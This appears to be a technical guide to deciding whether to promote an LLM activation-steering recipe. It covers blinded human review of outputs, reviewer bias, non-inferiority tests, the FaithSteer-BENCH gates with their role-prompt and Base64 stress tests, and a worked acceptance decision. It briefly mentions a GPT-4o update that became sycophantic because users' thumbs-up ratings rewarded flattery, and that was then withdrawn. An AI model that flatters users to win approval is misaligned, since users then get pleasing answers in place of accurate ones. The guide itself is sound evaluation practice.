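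We also can't tell from this case how reliable such hunches are. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and the company wrote both accounts after it knew the outcome. A hunch is a good reason to delay a launch for a day to read outputs. If that reading turns up no examples to support the hunch, rejecting the recipe would be harder to justify.

### What reading costs and where it goes wrong

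In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing traits, from a formal tone to rhyme, in two models, and combined up to four steering vectors at a time. They say human evaluation isn't feasible with so many settings, and they rely on LLM judges.

They are right about a search on that scale, but a team only has to read the outputs of the recipe it plans to promote. The company's review takes one person five hours and 20 minutes, at two minutes for each of the 60 pairs and one minute for each of the 200 in the counting sample.

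Reading a few outputs can help explain the scores, even in a large study. Subbiah and colleagues found that many traits scored differently when the task changed from answering short questions to writing summaries and emails. "Tweet style" scores, for example, rose sharply in both models. But the judge also changed. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Earlier work had checked the first judge against people for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which are very different from tweet style and rhyming. Reading five outputs per trait in each model, 360 in total, would take about six hours and would help show whether the writing had changed or only the judging.

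Having a model draft the notes can also save time. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of how models handle text presented as images, GPT-5.2 labelled 1,000 sampled errors and produced 415 initial labels. People reviewed every change it proposed and did the final grouping. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), the model also does the grouping and counting.

Both studies started from answers already known to be wrong, but a steering team has to find the bad answers first. Szymanski and colleagues also had five models write criteria, which mostly described what was already in the prompt or the answer. Unlike the people, the models wrote no criteria for missing content, which is the problem with the "be concise" recipe. The models were from 2024 or earlier and had minimal instructions, so current ones may do better. For now, it seems safer to have a model sort the notes than do all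 the reading.

By the rule of three, a fault that doesn't appear in 24 random outputs could still affect up to about 12% of answers. Also reading outputs with high and low scores helps only with faults that affect the scores. People can also overreact to a single bad output. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which people with little prompt-writing experience rejected potentially good prompts after one failure.

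People who have spent a month on a recipe want and expect it to be better. Hiding which answers came from the recipe helps only partly, since a "be concise" recipe, for example, is easy to recognise from its shorter answers. At least one reviewer should not have worked on the recipe. The team can also include a few pairs in which both answers come from the default. A reviewer who keeps praising the shorter answer in those pairs is probably responding to length, not to the recipe.

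Reviewers' standards can also shift between reviews. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Between rounds, Zhang et al. tuned the idea-selection system to match the first-round ratings. The second set of ideas scored 0.29 points higher out of 10, which looks like a modest success.

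However, each researcher had also rated one human-written idea in both rounds without being told that it would come up again. Its score rose by 0.44 although the idea hadn't changed. Subtracting each researcher's shift on that idea turns the gain of 0.29 into a loss of 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The rise of 0.44 could be chance, so the study doesn't prove that the researchers had become more generous, but it does show that a small gain between two rounds of ratings is poor evidence of improvement. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some unchanged items in every round. Reading the old and new recipes' answers together has much the same benefit. A team that instead compares this month's fault counts with last month's should have its reviewers re-count some of the old outputs.

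Human approval can become a flawed score like any other, as thumbs-up ratings did for GPT-4o. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who sometimes valued an answer's length and apparent effort over its accuracy, and who trusted answers more when they cited several references. If a team keeps whichever recipe its reviewers like best, it will gradually select for whatever impresses them.

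Asking reviewers to find faults instead of stating preferences makes this less likely, because a reviewer who has to point to the missing step can't reward an answer just for sounding helpful. Reviewers also need something to check the answers against. The company's reviewers can compare each answer with the help page, or follow the answer's instructions on a test account and see whether the deleted folder comes back.

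## Deciding whether to promote the recipe

A review lists the recipe's faults and how often each occurred, and someone then has to decide whether the recipe is good enough. The team should write the rules for that decision before the held-out run, because people who have seen the results can usually find a standard that their candidate meets. Suppose a candidate is no better than the current recipe on any of ten independent measures, and each measure has a 2.5% chance of showing a false gain. There is a 22% chance that at least one measure will show a gain, and a team that sets its rules afterwards can decide that this measure mattered most.

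### Acceptance rules

Most recipes need only a few rules:

- The target behaviour has to improve by a minimum amount, large enough to justify the switch.
- Scores on off-target prompts may not fall by more than a set maximum.
- No group of prompts may do worse than a set limit.
- Certain faults, such as answering harmful requests that the current recipe refuses, block promotion however good the averages are.

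Spotify uses a similar rule for changes to its product. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rule in detail. In the paper's example, a change is meant to increase music listening, but it mustn't reduce podcast listening too much or make the app crash for more users. Spotify also checks separately for errors in the experiment itself.

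### Showing that a loss is small

The maximum loss needs the most care, because failing to find a significant loss doesn't show that the loss is small. With only 20 arithmetic questions, even serious damage could go unnoticed.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the candidate. The team chooses a margin M, the largest loss it would accept, and calculates D, the candidate's score minus the current recipe's score on the same prompts. The candidate passes only if

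lower end of the 95% interval for D > −M

A recipe whose true loss is M or more then has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Here are four made-up results for general-knowledge accuracy with a margin of 3 percentage points.

| Estimated change | 95% interval | Significant loss? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −4.5 to 3.5 | No | No |
| −0.5 | −2.0 to 1.0 | No | Yes |
| −1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
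| −4.0 | −6.0 to −2.0 | Yes | No |

The recipe in the top row may be harmless, but the test was too small to show it. The recipe in the third row is probably slightly worse than the current one, but by an amount the team had agreed to accept.

People often claim that two models are equivalent without first stating how large a difference they would accept. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, was equivalent to the original, and found no such margin stated in advance for any of them.

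For questions with right and wrong answers, the variance of the paired differences is roughly the share of questions that only one of the two versions gets right. The median share was 12% in Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons. With M in place of δ, the earlier formula for the number of prompts gives 7.85 × 0.12 / 0.03², or about 1,050 questions for a margin of 3 points. A margin of 2 points takes about 2,350 questions, and the smallest margin that 500 questions can support is 4.3 points. These figures assume that the two recipes are really equal. Steering may change more answers than compression does, which would require more questions.

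The margin should reflect what users would tolerate rather than how much testing the team can do. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a consultation draft, warns against picking an arbitrary margin just because a trial of feasible size can achieve it. It also strongly discourages changing the margin after the trial, since it is hard to show that the results didn't influence the change.

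*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) justifies its margin more concretely. It allows compressed coding models to lose up to 3 points, less than the smallest gain (5.2 points) from moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion one. The verdicts would be the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. This check is useful, but the range is narrow, so a slightly looser margin might have changed a verdict.

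A margin chosen after the main results are known is still worth reporting if that timing is disclosed. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that use tools, reports a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested at that stage. All five intervals fell within the margin, and *PRISM* calls the finding exploratory.

Unlike tests for a gain, non-inferiority tests also become easier to pass when the measure is poor. If a judge gives almost every answer full marks for fluency, any two recipes will look equally fluent. One safeguard is to score a deliberately over-strong version of the recipe as well. If the off-target tests miss the damage that version does, they can't be used to clear the candidate.

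A candidate that has to pass several non-inferiority tests doesn't need a stricter significance level for each one. As Schultzberg and colleagues explain, a recipe that does more harm than one margin allows can be promoted only if it passes that test by luck, and the other tests only make promotion harder. But good recipes may also fail. If ten independent tests each have 80% power, a harmless recipe passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising the power of each test to 98% brings the overall chance above 80%, but takes about twice as many prompts.

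### FaithSteer-BENCH, a published set of rules

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed acceptance rules to steering methods. It tests contrastive activation addition, two methods based on the directions in which activations vary most, and inference-time intervention (ITI). ITI trains a classifier to separate the two groups of activations, then steers along the direction that separates them. The tests use two-option questions and cover eight behaviours, including refusal and hallucination. The main score, called the control score here, is the average probability the model gives the target answer.

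Ding and colleagues choose one steering strength for each method, using calibration questions that don't appear in any later test. They keep that strength fixed across those tests because a team using a recipe in practice can't retune it for every new kind of prompt.

When the calibration questions come from several datasets, the rule compares strengths by a fixed quantile of their scores instead of the mean. This made-up example shows why this choice can matter.

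| | Control score on five datasets | Mean | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Strength B | 0.78, 0.75, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

A has a higher mean than B but does little on two of the datasets. B works fairly well on all five and has the higher 25th percentile. A would also score higher on a high quantile, so a team that copies this rule should choose a low one.

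If two strengths score about the same, the rule is to choose the one whose neighbours also score well. A strength of 8 that scores 0.70, with 0.69 and 0.68 on either side, is a safer choice than a strength of 14 that scores 0.71, with 0.52 and 0.49 on either side. Nearby strengths usually have similar scores, so an isolated peak is more likely to be due to chance.

The method must then pass three gates. Ding and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting results on separate development data, and they used the same thresholds for every method and model.

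| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | Control score of at least 0.70, and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model; accuracy at least 0.05 above it; variance across questions no more than 0.020 |
| Capability | Average accuracy on four general benchmarks falls by no more than 0.02 |
| Robustness | Control score keeps at least 80% of its normal value in the worst stress test |

Five of the six stress tests change the prompt. They add a role, add a rule the model must follow, relabel options A and B as 1 and 2, translate the question into Chinese, or encode it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The sixth leaves the prompt unchanged and rebuilds the steering vector from a small fraction of the construction examples.

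The published verdicts on all three gates cover refusal only, for contrastive activation addition and ITI in four models. That makes eight combinations.

| Gate | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|
| Control | 0 of 8 |
| Capability | 4 of 8 (contrastive activation addition in every model) |
| Robustness | 1 of 8 (contrastive activation addition in Gemma-7B) |
| All three | 0 of 8 |

The result for control depends heavily on the thresholds. Three of the models already had control scores of 0.62 to 0.67 without steering, and none gained the required 0.15. Gemma-7B started at 0.42 and gained enough with both methods, but finished at 0.58 and 0.64, below the required 0.70. A team with a different starting point could reasonably set different thresholds.

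The capability gate separated the two methods clearly. Contrastive activation addition lost at most 1.75 percentage points, while ITI lost between 5 and 11.

Teams shouldn't copy the robustness gate's use of a ratio between the stressed and normal scores. A ratio makes weak recipes look robust because their normal scores are already close to chance and have little room to fall. With contrastive activation addition, the control score in Gemma-7B fell from 0.58 to 0.48 under Base64. It passed because it kept 83% of its normal value, although 0.48 is about what guessing between two options would give. In Llama-2-7B, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.51. It failed because it kept only 66% of its normal value, even though it was still higher than the score in Gemma-7B. A better gate would require a minimum gain over the unsteered model under the same stress.

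The stress results don't include the unsteered model, so we can't tell from them why scores fell. Under Base64, all eight refusal scores were between 0.46 and 0.51. Steering may have stopped working, or the models may have been unable to read the questions.

In one of the paper's examples, contrastive activation addition fell from 0.78 to 0.67 on hallucination in Llama-2-7B when the prompt assigned a new role and told the model that an AI governance body was evaluating steering vectors. However, this model's unstressed results for hallucination and corrigibility are identical, both without steering and with every steering method, which looks like a copying error. The hallucination row is probably the wrong one, because it lists an accuracy of 0.28 for a method that scored 0.62 to 0.73 in four of the stress tests. The true effect of the role prompt could therefore be much smaller than 0.11.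 In Gemma-7B, the same prompt lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.75.

The benchmark has other limits. It uses only multiple-choice questions, and its models are old (the newest, Qwen2.5, dates from 2024). Most accuracies are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 questions per behaviour, and it reports no confidence intervals. The capability gate therefore compares an estimate with a limit of 0.02 without allowing for chance, as a non-inferiority test would. Yang and colleagues add that the benchmark doesn't measure side effects on language quality or safety. Its order of work is still worth copying, though not with the same thresholds.

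### What to compare the recipe with

The candidate should be compared with three alternatives on the same prompts, with the same judge and decoding settings. The comparison with the current recipe matters most, because the candidate would replace it.

Comparing each candidate with the unsteered model measures the total benefit and damage from steering, while comparing it only with its predecessor can hide a slow decline. If each promotion is allowed to lower the general knowledge score by up to 3 points, five promotions could lower it by 15. A second limit on the total drop from the unsteered model prevents this.

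Including the unsteered model also checks the evaluation itself. If the current recipe suddenly shows little advantage over the unsteered model, something is probably wrong with the prompts or the judge. Drug trials sometimes use a similar design, comparing a new treatment with both an existing one and a placebo. The European Medicines Agency considers this the best design scientifically, but withholding an effective treatment is often unethical, a problem steering teams rarely have.

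The remaining alternative to compare with the recipe is a plain instruction in the prompt, since no activation method that Yang and colleagues tested beat prompting on the overall trade-off between effect and side effects. The instruction should also be tuned, because trying 14 steering strengths but only one hasty instruction isn't a fair comparison. On Gemma-2-2B, a fixed sentence with the concept filled in raised the concept score by 0.77 and reduced relevance by 0.30. The prompts in the earlier language table, which another model had written for each concept, raised the concept score by 0.96 and reduced relevance by 0.11.

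### A decision from start to finish

Suppose a gardening magazine runs a household-advice assistant, and a steering recipe makes it bring up gardening where the subject fits. The team builds a new vector, tries 14 strengths on 50 selection prompts and freezes the best one, which has a combined score of 0.92. While reading those outputs, the team notices that some mentions of gardening have no connection to the rest of the answer. It defines that fault and writes its acceptance rules.

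The keeper of the sealed set then runs all four versions on 400 held-out prompts, 40 in each of ten groups.

| Version | Combined score on 400 held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.06 |
| Plain instruction | 0.70 |
| Current recipe | 0.74 |
| New recipe | 0.78 |

On the same 400 prompts, the new recipe scores 0.78 and the current recipe scores 0.74, a gain of 0.04 with a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.12. Using the new recipe's selection score of 0.92 instead would inflate the gain to 0.18. The drop of 0.14 from the selection score matches the selection bias that the earlier table gives for 14 settings and 50 prompts, although harder prompts may have contributed.

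Reviewers also read the answers to 60 randomly chosen prompts without knowing which recipe produced them. They find that nine of the new recipe's answers contain a mention that doesn't fit the rest of the text, compared with two of the current recipe's.

| Rule, written before the run | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score rises by at least 0.05, and the whole interval is above 0 | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.12) | Fail |
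| General-knowledge accuracy is non-inferior, with a margin of 3 points | −0.8 (−2.6 to 1.0) on 1,200 questions | Pass |
| No group scores more than 0.30 below the current recipe | Worst group: −0.11 | Pass |
| No more than 5% of the answers read have a bolted-on mention | 9 of 60 (15%) | Fail |
| No endless loops or newly answered harmful requests | None found | Pass |

The team keeps the current recipe. The average gain is below the minimum and could easily be chance. The bolted-on mentions are harder to attribute to chance. If their true rate were 5%, nine or more would appear in 60 answers only about 0.3% of the time.

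The limit for the worst group is loose because, with only 40 prompts, each group's interval extends about 0.25 either way.

This result doesn't show that the new recipe is worse on the combined score, since a true gain of 0.10 would also fit the interval. But testing the same recipe on more prompts probably wouldn't help. If the true gain is 0.04, detecting it with 80% power would take about 3,100 prompts, and the gain would still be below the minimum and the bolted-on mentions would remain.

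Changing the recipe could reverse the decision. Suppose the team lowers the strength, tests the result on 500 new sealed prompts, and finds a gain of 0.10 with an interval of 0.03 to 0.17. Reviewers find a bolted-on mention in five of 200 answers, or 2.5%. If the new recipe also passes the other rules, the team should promote it.

The team could also have used a different rule for the gain if the new recipe had a practical advantage, such as running faster. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts a method as progress when it is non-inferior and uses fewer resources. With a margin of 0.05, the original result would have qualified as non-inferior, because the lower end of its interval is −0.04. But the team would have had to choose that rule beforehand, and the bolted-on mentions would still have blocked the promotion.

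### When the score and the readers disagree

The decision would have been harder if the score had clearly improved and the readers had still found nine bolted-on mentions. The recipe should still have failed, because the rules included a limit on such mentions. It would also have made sense to check how much of the gain came from those mentions.

An answer with an awkward mention can earn 1.5 on the combined score. If all such answers did, the new recipe's nine added 9 × 1.5 / 60 = 0.225 to its average, and the current recipe's two added 0.05. The new recipe originally led by only 0.04, so its lead would have disappeared if the judge had given these answers about a quarter less credit.

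If readers find a serious fault that the rules don't cover, the rules shouldn't force a promotion. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency doesn't automatically approve a drug that passes a non-inferiority test. The team can delay the decision, count how often the fault appears in fresh outputs, and ask someone outside the project whether it would have been a blocking fault if anyone had thought of it. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after letting good metrics outweigh this kind of warning.

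If readers prefer a recipe that failed on its score, the judge's instructions may be wrong. The team can then correct them and score both recipes again on new sealed prompts. It shouldn't promote the recipe on the readers' preference alone, because then the written rules would apply only when people liked the result.

### What to record

The record should let someone who wasn't involved repeat the test and understand the decision. It needs:

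- the full recipe, including the vector file, and the exact version of the model and the software that runs it;
- the acceptance rules, with the date on which the team wrote them;
- every held-out prompt, with its group and family, and the log of who looked at the results;
- each version's output and scores for each prompt;
- the judge model, its instructions and the code that reads its replies;
- the reviewers' notes, the decision and what would change it.

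*vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes an add-on for vLLM, a program for running language models. The add-on's settings file specifies the steering method, strength, layers and vector, but any request can override them. The team should log the settings each test request used, because the file alone may not show them.

Scoring code belongs in the record because small changes to it can have large effects on scores. Singh changed only the filter that extracts final answers from a model's replies to maths problems, and the reported accuracy on the same replies rose from 0.232 to 0.566.

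Average scores can also hide changes on individual prompts. Singh compared two compressed versions of a model on 1,000 maths problems, and their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points. Yet from one version to the other, 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. With scores for each prompt, a team can see such changes and later check whether they fall mostly in one group.

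### When to test again

A promotion is valid only for the model, settings and users in the test, so if any of them changes, the recipe needs a new promotion.

A new model version calls for a retest, because the steering vector comes from the old version's activations and may not have the same effect in the new one. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studies a similar problem in probes, small classifiers that read activations to detect things like harmful requests. People often compress or fine-tune a model while leaving its probes unchanged, and the probes can become unreliable. Steering vectors also depend on activations staying much the same, though the paper isn't direct evidence about them. The retest should include the unsteered model and the plain instruction again, because a newer model may follow the instruction so well that steering is no longer worthwhile.

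**New decoding settings.** A new temperature or repetition penalty makes the recipe a new candidate.

**New users.** A Spanish edition of the magazine, for example, would need its own held-out prompts and reviewers.

If the recipe hasn't changed, the old held-out prompts are suitable for checking a software update or a compressed model. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses the fact that people don't have to label a prompt when both versions give the same final answer, since the difference must be zero. If greedy decoding produces identical answers to 280 of the 400 prompts, people need to rate only the other 120, and an average loss of 0.10 on those means a loss of 0.03 overall. This helps little at a temperature of 1.0, where answers usually differ even if nothing has changed.

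Problems can also appear without any planned change, so the team should keep monitoring after a promotion and have the previous recipe ready. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a system that does this for software component upgrades in robots and similar agents. The system tracks success rates, anomalies and human interventions, and can restore the old version when they cross set thresholds. It can also keep the withdrawn version available for further testing outside live use. A steering team could track the share of replies that loop, the length of answers and the number of user complaints, and write down the rollback thresholds before the new recipe goes live.
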